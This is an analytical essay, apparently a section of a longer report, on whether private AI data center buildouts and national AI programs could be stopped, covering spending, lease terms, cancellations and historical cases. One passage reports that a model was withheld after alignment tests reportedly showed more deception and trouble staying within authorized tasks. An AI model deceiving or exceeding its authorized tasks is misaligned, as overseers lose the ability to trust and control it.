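Private companies pay for most AI data centers with their own cash or loans, so these projects do not depend on a yearly vote in Congress, as the Super Collider did. But the companies still depend on lenders, landlords, suppliers and local officials, any of whom can stop a project.

AI capability is advancing fast, and the compute buildout may well earn back its cost. But the returns might disappoint, or a company or government might judge an AI system too dangerous. How hard it would be to stop depends on which of these is the reason, and on whether the aim is to stop a single site, one company's program or the whole buildout.

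### What the companies have spent and promised

Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud computing networks, do most of the building. Their capital spending rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The credit rating agency Moody's forecast in August that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave would spend about $785 billion in 2026. Their data center lease commitments had passed $1.2 trillion, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Capital alone no longer clears a site*.

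On 1 December Moody's put the six companies' spending at $800 billion for this year and more than $1 trillion for next year, according to *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The companies generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June, so they must find roughly $156 billion elsewhere. Moody's expects them to rely more on debt and expects demand for AI computing to hold up in 2027.

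They have also promised to spend far more than they have spent. Five of the six companies (all but CoreWeave) had $2.8 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments, up from $350 billion in 2023, according to a September count by Moody's that 杨 summarized in *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元*. These include more than $1 trillion in leases on unfinished data centers, $1.57 trillion in contracts for chips and other supplies, and $137 billion in guarantees.

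Other counts differ because they cover different companies and contracts. According to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026), Morgan Stanley found $1.1 trillion in leases that had not yet begun, and $1.7 trillion in purchase commitments when it included the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. The rating agency KBRA (2026) reached $3.2 trillion for the same seven companies, including the most they could owe on guarantees.

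The companies have not yet paid any of this money, so it is not a sunk cost. In the lock-in formula it counts toward T, the termination cost, only to the extent that a company cannot cancel, sublet or resell what it has agreed to take. The $2.8 trillion is more than four times the six companies' yearly cash flow, but the payments are spread over many years, and Moody's does not expect all of the commitments to lead to payments.

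### What a half-built data center is worth

In the Goldman Sachs analysis *Tracking Trillions*, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) assume that an AI chip costs about $80,500, including its share of the server, and draws 3 kilowatts. For each megawatt, they assume $15 million for the building and $2.5 million for new power supply. If a sixth of the electricity goes to cooling and other overheads, a one-gigawatt site could run about 278,000 chips. On these figures, the site would cost about $40 billion, with roughly $22 billion for the chips and $18 billion for the building and power.

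Companies usually buy the chips last. Amazon's managers have said that it typically buys servers a few months before a data center opens (Bryant, 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*). The walls, cooling and power can therefore be nearly complete while more than half of the cost is still unspent. The owner can still stop at that late stage, unless it has already signed a contract to buy the chips.

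Chips lose value quickly. Lee and Greenbaum put their useful life at four to six years, and Nvidia releases a new design every year. A $50,000 chip that a company writes off evenly over five years is worth $30,000 on its books after two, but a buyer may offer much less if the newest chips do far more work per dollar. But rents for some of Nvidia's older chips are still high enough to suggest that they stay useful for five years or more. Lee and Greenbaum caution that the current shortage of computing power could explain those rents.

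The short life of chips also weakens lock-in over time. A company that replaces its chips every five years must decide three more times during a building's 20-year life whether to buy another set. A data center is therefore more like Lockheed's airliner than a railway tunnel, because its owner must keep spending money for it to earn revenue.

Buildings and power equipment last longer but may not find a buyer. Lee and Greenbaum report that centers designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling that the next chips need. The grid connection may be the most valuable part of an unfinished site. Developers in some regions wait five to seven years for one, and Morgan Stanley recommends converting old Bitcoin-mining sites because they already have power. FactSet (2026) notes that SpaceX, and reportedly Meta, have also moved to lease out capacity they do not need themselves.

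### What it costs to leave a contract

American data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years. Tenants now want shorter ones that match the life of the chips, as Moody's explained in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). A landlord asked to build something so specialized for a short lease wants protection, and often gets a residual value guarantee. If the tenant leaves and the property is then worth less than an agreed amount, the guarantee requires the tenant to pay the difference.

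Meta has signed leases of this kind for a campus that will open in 2029. It promised $12.3 billion in rent for the first four years and can renew for up to 20 years in total. Its guarantee covers the first 16 years and starts at about $28 billion, then declines. Suppose the guaranteed amount has fallen to $24 billion after four years. If the campus is worth at least that much, Meta can leave without paying anything. If it is worth $10 billion, Meta may owe $14 billion, about four and a half years' rent at the initial rate, so it might prefer to stay.

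Under the guarantee, leaving the campus is cheap for Meta when other companies want it, but becomes expensive as demand for the campus and its salvage value fall. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it does not consider a payment probable.

Lenders have been protecting themselves too. According to Moody's, as quoted in Construction Dive, more new projects can repay their construction debt within the first lease term. The tenant is free to leave when that term ends, though it probably pays higher rent until then.

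Companies that rent data centers and sell computing can have leases that outlast their customer contracts. CoreWeave signs data center leases of 15 years or more but rents the computing to customers for shorter periods, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It has $72 billion of liabilities and would still owe the rent if its customers left.

Customers can have much easier terms. Anthropic agreed to buy $44.6 billion of computing from Nscale, a London startup, but Bryant found in Nscale's IPO paperwork that Anthropic may be entitled to end the deal "without liability" if Nscale misses its delivery dates. Other buyers have signed take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay whether or not they use the capacity. Total contract value is therefore a poor guide to how locked in a customer is unless the exit clauses are also known.

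### One site, one company, the whole industry

Suppose a company has paid $18 billion for the building and power of the gigawatt site and has a binding order for $22 billion of chips. It then learns that the finished site will be worth only $30 billion. It should never have started, but finishing now gains $30 billion − $22 billion = $8 billion. The value of stopping depends on how many other projects are stopping too. The resale values in this table are invented and given in billions of dollars.

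| What stops | Sale of building and power | Loss on the chips ordered | Result of stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 12 | 0, because other sites use them | 12 | Stop |
| One company's program | 12 | 6 | 6 | Finish |
| The whole buildout | 3 | 14 | −11 | Finish |

A binding chip order does not tie a company to one site, because the company can send the chips elsewhere. A company that drops its whole program must sell the chips. In the second row, finishing is better only because the order is binding. Without the order, stopping would bring in 12, which is more than finishing would. When every company sells at once, there are few buyers for chips or anything else.

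A severe slump would change the last row because it would also reduce the value of the finished site. If that value fell to $10 billion, finishing would lose $12 billion and stopping would lose $11 billion, so construction should end.

Companies can also end a program by finishing what they have begun and starting nothing new. The main obstacle is then their contracts for later years, which vary widely in size. Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment website, put Microsoft's off-balance-sheet commitments at about $339 billion and Amazon's at about $210 billion, split almost evenly between leases and purchases. Microsoft, which has the highest possible credit rating, could probably pay to exit many of its contracts, but a smaller company that relies on borrowed money could not.

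The whole buildout has no single owner who could stop it. It would end only if many companies decided to stop, lenders refused to fund them, or governments intervened.

### Why companies might keep building

Debt gives lenders a stake in completion. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that the six largest hyperscalers will spend more cash than their operations bring in this year and next. *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known* (Jones, 2026) reports that S&P analysts think the biggest technology companies probably have more AI-linked liabilities than is now known, though they see no need to change any ratings. A lender that has paid for half of a data center may do better to pay for the rest, as the bank does in Dewatripont and Maskin's model.

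Rivalry can keep companies building even when they would all gain from building less. Suppose the finished site is worth $30 billion to its owner, but $15 billion of that would come from customers taken from competitors. The site would then add only $15 billion for the industry, less than the $22 billion still to pay. Each company would finish its own site because it is worth more to that company than the remaining cost, but together they would lose money on every one. An agreement to stop might help them, but it would be risky under competition law, and any company that broke it would gain.

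Suppliers and developers also depend on a few customers. According to Parekh, SB Energy, a data center developer majority-owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, has not yet completed a data center and needs $174 billion to fulfill contracts that should bring in $430 billion, mostly from OpenAI. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contracts. If one large customer stopped its program, several such firms could go bankrupt, but this gives the customer a reason to continue only if it would need them again or had lent them money.

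Competition with China makes a government ban less likely. Morgan Stanley does not expect Washington to impose a national moratorium, because that would weaken the United States against China, and it expects federal help with permits and energy to continue. But general federal support for building will not rescue a company whose customers have left.

Some commentators expect the government to go further. In September Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, said that the only way to deal with the liability of the leading AI laboratories was to ask the government to "nationalise us, please". *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* (Feeley, 2026) extends the argument to data center debt and predicts that Washington will end up holding the risk. This is one writer's opinion, but if enough lenders shared it, they would lend more freely to doubtful projects, which is how a soft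 budget constraint begins.

### What stopped in 2026

In 2026 many news outlets reported that half of the data center capacity due in the United States that year would be late or cancelled. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traced the claim to a Bloomberg article of 1 April. Bloomberg had used data from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 gigawatts to open during the year and found only about 5 under construction. Other outlets then reported the capacity that was not yet under construction as cancelled.

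Knuhtsen and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks data centers with satellite images and local filings. They counted more than 5 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction at the two largest hyperscalers alone. Over six months, their forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and their forecast for space that companies rent from other operators changed by less than 5%. They concluded that most of the delayed or cancelled projects never had the financing, equipment or grid connection to open in 2026.

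SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to companies and investors, so it has an interest in discrediting free alternatives. Its explanation is still convincing, because developers announce far more than anyone could build. By April, companies had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts to the main Texas grid, where demand has never exceeded about 85 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis regards 311 gigawatts of those requests as phantom demand.

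Other counts followed in the autumn. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reported one of them, and Bryant and Parekh reported the rest.

| Who counted | Figure | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Currence, a market research firm | Half of the large projects announced for 2026 | Projects that had not broken ground |
| RegLayer, a regulatory data firm | At least 47 large projects in 2026 | Projects that developers or officials had delayed, withdrawn or blocked |
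| Bernstein, an investment research firm | About 35% of the planned American pipeline | Plans that its analysts find credible |
| Goldman Sachs | 50% of planned capacity | Capacity that may arrive in the near term |

Secondhand reports have also distorted these figures. The *Financial Times* published RegLayer's count, and *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) then described all 47 projects as having fallen through, although some were only late. None of the four figures gives the share of half-built data centers that their owners abandoned, which would be the best measure of lock-in.

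Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus in OpenAI's Stargate program, is the best-documented case of a heavily funded project in trouble. It is late but has not been cancelled. State regulators doubted that its gas turbines would stay within pollution limits, so Oracle, the intended tenant, withdrew the application in April and switched to fuel cells. These also need gas, but the state refused a pipeline route across its land, and federal regulators then opened a full review. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for first power to 2029.

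Oracle has since issued a force majeure notice, which invokes a clause excusing a party from its obligations when events outside its control prevent it from meeting them. Bryant reports that even if Oracle can defer the rent, it still appears to owe some payments to the project's lenders. Those payments would reduce what it could save by leaving.

Lenders became more cautious in the autumn. New AI debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, and the price of one CoreWeave bond fell so far that it yielded more than 15%. SB Energy put its stock market listing on hold. Monthly borrowing swings widely with a few large deals, but weaker companies are under pressure. The largest companies are less exposed because most of their money still comes from their own operations, and Moody's raised its spending forecast after lending tightened.

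Local opposition has stopped some projects. In October Amazon dropped a $427 million plan for the former George Washington University campus in Ashburn, Virginia (Hong 2026, *Amazon abandons $427 million GW campus data center plan*), which residents and elected officials had been fighting (Alnwick 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). Amazon had planned four data centers there. It will now give Loudoun County 25 acres worth $65 million and add $5 million for housing (Potomac Local News 2026, *Amazon drops data center plan for GW campus in Ashburn*). The site will become homes and other mixed development (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*). In August Amazon had also given up three data centers at a Maryland nuclear plant after months of opposition (Fox Baltimore 2026, *Amazon abandons Calvert County data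 centers after community pushes back*).

The Ashburn land kept much of its value because it had other uses and Amazon had not yet built the data centers. The whole plan was worth about 0.2% of the commitments that Advisor Perspectives counted for Amazon. The case is good evidence that a company can drop a site early, but it is not evidence that Amazon would find it easy to drop its whole program.

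Data centers are hard to protect by political engineering because each one concentrates noise, water use and new power lines on its neighbors. *Financial Times* research cited by Parekh found that more than 1,000 American communities have tried to restrict AI infrastructure this year. Morgan Stanley finds that opposition grows faster than a project's size, so the largest sites may be the hardest to begin. Opponents have less power once construction is under way. Knuhtsen and colleagues find that local resistance rarely kills a well-financed project, though it can delay one by months or longer.

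### Whose money the estimates put at risk

Project backers usually lowball costs to win approval only when someone else is paying. If Amazon underestimates the cost of its own data center, Amazon bears the loss, so its directors have good reason to want an accurate estimate. The managers proposing the site may still be too optimistic, since a large program can help their careers while shareholders carry most of the risk.

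Developers building for others have more reason to overpromise. Nearly half of the planned American capacity belongs to companies that have never built a data center, according to figures from the research firm BloombergNEF that Bryant cites. One developer with no track record in America promised the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey campus in four months. SemiAnalysis estimates that it took 10 or 11 months, which is still fast for the industry. Customers can protect themselves from such promises with exit clauses like Anthropic's, but lenders then carry more of the risk.

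The public bears costs that the companies' budgets leave out. Local governments grant tax concessions in return for promised investment, and they may get little for the lost revenue if a site opens late or closes early. In August the governor of Texas ordered an audit of every data center project seeking a grid connection. Developers must disclose their public incentives, electricity needs, water use and owners. The audit could expose unrealistic plans before the public has spent much on them.

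Closing a data center can leave a larger bill for grid equipment. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on lines and substations for one campus and plans to recover $20 million a year from it over 30 years. If the campus closes after six years, the utility's other customers are left to pay the remaining $480 million. In July, Virginia's regulator ordered Dominion Energy to develop a system for large new customers to contribute to the cost of equipment built specially for them.

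The timing of such a charge affects lock-in. A company that pays the $600 million at the start cannot recover it by staying open, so the payment should not influence a later decision to close. If the company instead owes the unpaid balance when it leaves, closing costs more, which gives it a reason to keep an unprofitable site running. Both arrangements protect other customers, but paying at the start leaves the company freer to stop, provided it can raise the money.

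Demolition costs could instead make private projects too easy to abandon. *Could today's AI data centers become tomorrow's abandoned eyesores?* (Neuman, 2026) reports concern about who will pay to remove these buildings if the technology moves on or their developers go bankrupt. A bankrupt developer can leave the cost of demolition to the county. Its private termination cost is then too low, so it may abandon a site that would be cheaper overall to finish or convert. A demolition deposit paid before construction would reduce this risk.

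### Stopping for safety

A company saves its own money by stopping a project with poor returns, but stopping for safety may mean giving up a profitable project to protect other people. Suppose a site costs 40, would be worth 60 to its owner, and would impose expected harm of 70 on everyone else, with no salvage value or termination cost. By the lock-in formula, the owner's lock-in point is 40 − 60 = −20, so the owner prefers finishing to stopping even before spending anything. For society, the benefit is 60 − 70 = −10 and the lock-in point is 40 − (−10) = 50. That is more than the whole site costs, so stopping is better for society at any point before the site is finished.

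Lenders and shareholders would eventually stop a private AI data center that earned poor returns, but they might not stop one just because it was dangerous. Stopping a dangerous but profitable data center would take regulation, legal liability or a company policy strong enough to outweigh the profit. The money the owner still expected to earn would be a much bigger obstacle than the money already spent.

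However, the danger usually comes from a particular model or use, and the same chips can run other models. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, told reporters that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. According to Reuters, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had shown more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Developers kept planning and building data centers for OpenAI.

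OpenAI was able to hold back one model without breaking a lease or cancelling a chip order, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Stopping a model can therefore be much easier than stopping a data center, at least when the delay is short and the company has other models to sell. A rule that held back every new advanced model for several years would be harder to sustain. Existing models could still use many of the chips, but companies would owe rent on new buildings planned for much more demand. If many companies tried to leave their leases at once, they would find few other tenants, and guarantees like Meta's would then cost the most.

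## Whether national AI programs would be hard to stop

Lenders and shareholders can eventually stop a private company from building data centers. A national AI program answers to ministers and legislators, who spend public money and may want the program for military strength or prestige as well as any revenue. The history of weapons and railway projects suggests such programs would be hard to stop, but governments have ended or shelved several public AI programs with little trouble.

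### Programs that governments ended

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge. MITI spent ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) on it, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The project's engineers designed "parallel inference machines", which split a chain of logical deductions among hundreds of processors.

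As the main project ended in 1992, MITI asked a committee to assess the results. The committee rated the research highly as science but thought companies could not turn it into products within a few years (Uchida, 1994, *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*). MITI then paid for a smaller two-year follow-on and closed the research institute, ICOT, in March 1995. The table shows how quickly the work shrank.

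| Fiscal year | Budget (billion yen) | Researchers at ICOT | Staff at partner companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.2 | 90 | 500 |
| 1992 | 3.6 | 60 | 200 |
| 1993 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |
| 1994 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |

Most of the researchers were on loan from computer companies, which took them back. About 30 others moved to major universities. Uchida, who worked at the institute, describes negotiations with the companies over who could stay, rather than a campaign to save the project. MITI had also given the project a fixed term, so no one had to admit failure to end it.

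The equipment was harder to reuse. Nearly all the software ran only on the inference machines, which hardly anyone outside the project had. The follow-on project, which cost ¥2.6 billion, or about 5% of the original spending, was mainly meant to make the software run on ordinary computers. In effect, MITI paid a little more to raise the original project's salvage value. ICOT gave the software away, and more than 2,100 people had copied files from it by late 1994. Two of the inference machines are now in the National Science Museum in Tokyo, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

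The United States responded to Japan's project with the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, hoping to produce a self-driving military vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz took over the DARPA office in charge of the work. He doubted that AI would soon produce useful results and cut its funding sharply. AI researchers objected, but most worked in universities and companies that had other sources of money. DARPA kept paying for parallel computers, which became part of a wider federal program in high-performance computing.

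Schwartz had not started the program, so this case fits the evidence that newcomers give up a predecessor's project more easily. It also shows that rivalry does not always protect a program. Fear of Japan had helped launch Strategic Computing, yet DARPA cut its AI work while the Fifth Generation project still had five years left.

### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In October 2023, Britain's Conservative government announced an £800 million exascale supercomputer, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, for the University of Edinburgh. The new Labour government shelved it in August 2024, along with £500 million for AI computing, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. The university had already spent £31 million, about 4% of the planned cost, on a building for the machine. That money came from the university's own budget, so ministers had almost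 no spending of their own to write off.

Peter Kyle, the science secretary, made the decision and told a parliamentary committee that the project "did not exist in the first place" because his predecessors had never allocated money to it, according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). His department was £1.3 billion short of what the previous government had promised. He could have cut other research, asked the Treasury for more or continued to promise money the department did not have. His Conservative opponent, Andrew Griffith, replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year.

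Technology entrepreneurs, a trade association and the Scottish government criticized the decision to cancel the Edinburgh supercomputer. John Womersley, an adviser to the university, compared it to the cancellation of the northern leg of the HS2 rail line. But he also admitted, according to Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024), that people in Edinburgh had known the machine "wasn't nailed down".

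The government reversed itself within a year. In June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer on the university's site, according to *University set to host £750m National Supercomputer* (2025), published by EPCC, the university's supercomputing center. EPCC's director, Parsons, describes a year of lobbying by academics, industry leaders and large public research institutions in *A new national supercomputer for Edinburgh*. The £750 million has to pay for electricity, staff and part of the data center as well as the machine.

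Builders started work in June 2026, and the government began looking for a supplier in July. EPCC (2026) expects a winner in early 2027 and a working service in early 2028. The national machine, ARCHER2, closed in November 2026, so researchers will have no national supercomputer for more than a year. Parsons finds the delay disappointing, though it has given scientists time to adapt their programs to the type of processor the new machine will use.

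The ministry lost little by shelving the project, but the delay hurt researchers. Parsons notes that each national supercomputer lasts about five years and that Britain has funded every one as a separate investment, which has repeatedly delayed replacements. Funding them this way makes both good and poor programs easy to stop. Ghana's councils similarly abandoned schools that were worth finishing.

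All of these programs were small compared with the current buildout, and none was close to producing a weapon. They show that an AI program isn't hard to stop just because a government calls it vital, but they are weak evidence about a program that costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The atomic bomb after Germany's defeat

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was far larger and more secret, and it lost its original purpose before it finished. The physicist Leo Szilard had helped persuade the American government to fund the research because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the spring of 1945 Germany was beaten. Szilard recalls in his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, that he asked what the scientists were now working for and found no sign that senior officials had seriously discussed the question.

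In May 1945 President Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Szilard argued that the government should not reveal the bomb, even by testing it, until it had decided how to handle atomic weapons after the war. Byrnes replied that the country had spent $2 billion and that Congress would want to know what the money had bought. He asked how anyone could get more money for atomic research "if you do not show results for the money which has been spent already".

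This sounds like a sunk-cost argument, and may partly have been one. But Byrnes was also thinking ahead to the next request to Congress. He was protecting a reputation, like the minister who finishes a bad project to avoid blame. The exchange was about testing and using the bomb, not closing the laboratories, and Szilard wanted to keep the research teams together after the war. The only account used here is Szilard's, which he recorded years later, after losing the argument.

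Byrnes had other reasons. He expected the war with Japan to last about another six months. He worried about Soviet troops in Hungary and Romania, and thought Russia might be "more manageable" if impressed by American military power. The Nuclear Museum calls this belief "atomic diplomacy". General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had also told him that Russia had no uranium, which would have made an American monopoly look long-lasting. Szilard doubted Groves's claim.

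With $2 billion spent and the first test less than two months away, the remaining cost was small. Under the lock-in formula, finishing was better than stopping for almost any positive benefit. But Byrnes could not use the $2 billion to answer Szilard's real objection, which was that the benefit might be negative because using the bomb could start an arms race that destroyed both the United States and the Soviet Union.

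Szilard's views had also changed. In January 1944 he urged officials to speed up the work because he thought the public would not accept the sacrifices needed for peace unless it had seen atomic weapons used in the war, according to *Leo Szilard*, from the Energy Department's office of scientific information (OSTI). Having made that argument, he could not easily claim that Germany's defeat had removed every reason for the bomb.

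Fear of Congress had earlier held the research back, when the government had spent very little on it. In June 1940 the chairman of the government's uranium committee dissolved a group of scientific advisers that included Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi. He explained that if the government spent about half a million dollars and the idea failed, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad if foreigners had recommended the spending. Szilard says the work then stood still for six months. Once officials had spent $2 billion, the same fear encouraged them to show results.

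### How secrecy shut out the critics

Secrecy made it hard for critics to reach anyone who could change the decision. Szilard believed the president was the only official outside the project he could safely talk to. Roosevelt died before reading his memorandum, and Szilard reached the new president's office only because he looked for a colleague from Kansas City, Truman's home territory. Groves then told one of Szilard's companions that Szilard had seriously breached security by giving Byrnes a secret document.

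In July Szilard organized a petition against using the bomb on Japanese cities. The first version drew more than 50 signatures at the Chicago laboratory, including those of all its leading physicists. The Army objected that the petition revealed the bomb's existence, although only people working on the bomb could sign it. Szilard reluctantly sent a milder version with 70 signatures through official channels. An editors' note in his reminiscences cites a magazine investigation, which found that Groves kept the petition for a week and that Truman never received it.

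After the war, Groves wanted the petition classified as secret. In a letter to Szilard, an Army intelligence officer guessed that Groves was worried readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project, which might have slowed the work. If the officer was right, Groves was using secrecy to protect the project's reputation as well as its technical knowledge.

Secrecy also slowed work on the bomb. Officials forbade the chemist Harold Urey to discuss large-scale production of uranium-235 with Fermi and Szilard. As a result, Szilard says, no American physicist could tell the government that a bomb was practical until British scientists, who could talk more freely, pointed it out. Secrecy can hide good news from a program's funder as well as bad, so it doesn't always help keep the program going.

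### What governments have promised now

In his November 2025 order creating the Genesis Mission, President Trump compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The mission is an Energy Department effort to speed up research by giving scientists AI models, federal data and computing power. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that it aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

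Its legal basis is much weaker than that ambition suggests. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the order that created it, lets agencies act only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress must still provide the money. A later president could revoke the order without asking Congress. But the order has no end date. The energy secretary must report to the president every year on the mission's progress and needs, but does not have to consider whether it should continue. The report goes through the president's science adviser, who leads the mission, and the White House budget director, so no outsider reviews it.

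The sums for the Genesis Mission range from firm awards to hoped-for funding. The first four figures in the table come from Wilkinson (2026), *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. The others come from the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) and Graham (2026), *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*.

| Money | Amount | Status |
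|---|---|---|
| White House request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers of Congress |
| Senate draft for Genesis work in three Energy Department offices | Up to $467.8 million | Not yet law |
| Commitments by about 15 federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Promised by the agencies |
| Pledges by industry | $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models and other help |
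| Call for research proposals in March 2026 | $293 million | More than 5,000 submissions |
| Second-phase research awards in October 2026 | $159 million | Announced |

These figures probably overlap, so adding them together would probably count some money twice. The agencies' $5 billion may also include research they would have funded anyway. The Senate's ceiling is about 39% of the White House request, but the two cover different offices, so the comparison is only rough.

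Congress has not passed the mission's budget for the 2027 fiscal year. The Energy Department is running on last year's funding under a temporary extension that expires on 11 December. House appropriators support the mission but have asked for more detail about its costs and infrastructure, according to AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists. Darío Gil, the official in charge, calls the mission a "decade-long endeavor" that cannot reach its intended scale without Congress.

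In the mission's first year, the Energy Department funded 297 projects across 369 institutions and switched on a supercomputer, Lux. Spreading the money so widely looks like political engineering, though it may only reflect where the scientists work. So far the mission would be fairly easy to shrink, since the department could let grants expire and use Lux for other research, and the companies contributing their own services could stop.

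Genesis could become harder to stop if it absorbed the ordinary research budget. Zhang describes reports that Gil's office is diverting research money to Genesis, though Gil disputes them. If physicists and chemists came to depend on Genesis for grants they used to get elsewhere, they would have good reason to defend it whether or not they thought AI was speeding up their work.

European governments buy many of their public supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union, its member states and industry. The EU regulation that established EuroHPC runs until the end of 2033, so unlike Genesis it has an expiry date. In September, EuroHPC chose the French company Bull to lead a €387 million contract for the LUMI-AI supercomputer (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). The French government had recently renationalized Bull, so it now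 has an interest in the supplier as well as in the computing. That could make it slower to cancel an order, though a single contract of this size would be a small obstacle to stopping a buildout.

China launched its best-known public computing scheme, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", in 2022. Planners chose eight regions as national hubs and encouraged data centers to move to the west, where power is cheaper. Local governments, state-owned firms and private companies all build there, so no single budget shows how much the state has committed. An outsider would struggle to tell whether officials had ended such a scheme, reduced it or renamed it.

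### A state-led project to build very advanced AI

None of these programs is an attempt by one government to build AI far more capable than people, but some advisers want such an attempt. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to reach artificial general intelligence, modeled on the Manhattan Project. It also recommended letting the government sign multiyear contracts with AI and data center companies.

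Annual budgets are one of the main reasons to expect a national AI program to be easier to stop than a railway. Congress ended the Super Collider by refusing to fund it for another year. Multiyear contracts would weaken that power because they would add penalties to the cost of stopping. A legislature also can't refuse money for a program it doesn't know about, and most members of Congress didn't know they were paying for an atomic bomb.

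Having one authority in charge could also make stopping easier, because a president could halt a government project with one order, whereas the private buildout has no single owner. However, the president would depend on the project's own managers for information about cost, progress and danger, much as British ministers relied on HS2 Ltd to tell them what cancelling its railway would cost. In 1945, critics inside the Manhattan Project had no reliable way to reach the president, the one person who could overrule it.

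If a government stopped a national AI program, the equipment would probably keep much of its value. The Fifth Generation's inference machines were hard to use for anything else, but AI chips can be used for weather forecasting, drug research or commercial models. The staff could also find other work, perhaps more easily than tunnel engineers could. These are inferences from the equipment and skills involved, since no government has yet stopped such a program.

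Rivalry is the strongest reason to expect that national AI programs would be hard to stop. Officials who believe a rival is close behind may expect to fall behind if they stop, and they could consider that a greater loss than the project's entire budget. That belief can also persist after the facts behind it change. The United States started its atomic bomb project out of fear of Germany but continued it after Germany's defeat, partly because Truman's adviser James Byrnes was by then thinking about Russia.

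Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for a US race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, undermines itself. That case usually assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that, under those assumptions, a race makes war between great powers more likely, because a rival would be desperate to prevent defeat, and also raises the risks of losing control of the AI and of weakening liberal democracy. They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and that cooperation is achievable.

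Invented payoffs show the difference. Each number is what one country gets.

| This country's choice | If the rival stops | If the rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 10 | 0 |
| Continue, in a trust dilemma | 7 | 2 |
| Continue, in a prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma the country does better by continuing whatever its rival does. In the trust dilemma it prefers to stop if the rival stops too, so its choice depends on p, the chance that the rival will stop:

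Stop: 10p

Continue: 7p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 5p

Stopping is better when p, the probability that the rival stops, is above 40%. If the country already has a large program, penalties, lost jobs and embarrassment might reduce the payoff from stopping by 2. Stopping is then worth 10p − 2, and p must exceed 80% for stopping to be better. If the reduction is more than 3, the government will continue even when it is certain that its rival will stop. This extension applies the lock-in formula to Katzke and Futerman's argument and suggests that an agreement would be easier to reach before either country had built a large program.

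Other writers also think that countries could choose restraint out of self-interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for cooperation and deterrence instead of a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. These arguments are about what rational governments should want, and are less informative about what an agency would do if its budget and prestige depended on continuing.

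That agency would also control much of the evidence. If its tests showed that a new model was dangerous, its managers could report the result and risk losing the program, or describe the problem as one that another year of funding would solve. The bank officers who rated weak borrowers as safe faced a similar choice, even though their work wasn't secret. Some staff would probably object, as the Chicago physicists did, but telling a legislator or a newspaper could be illegal.

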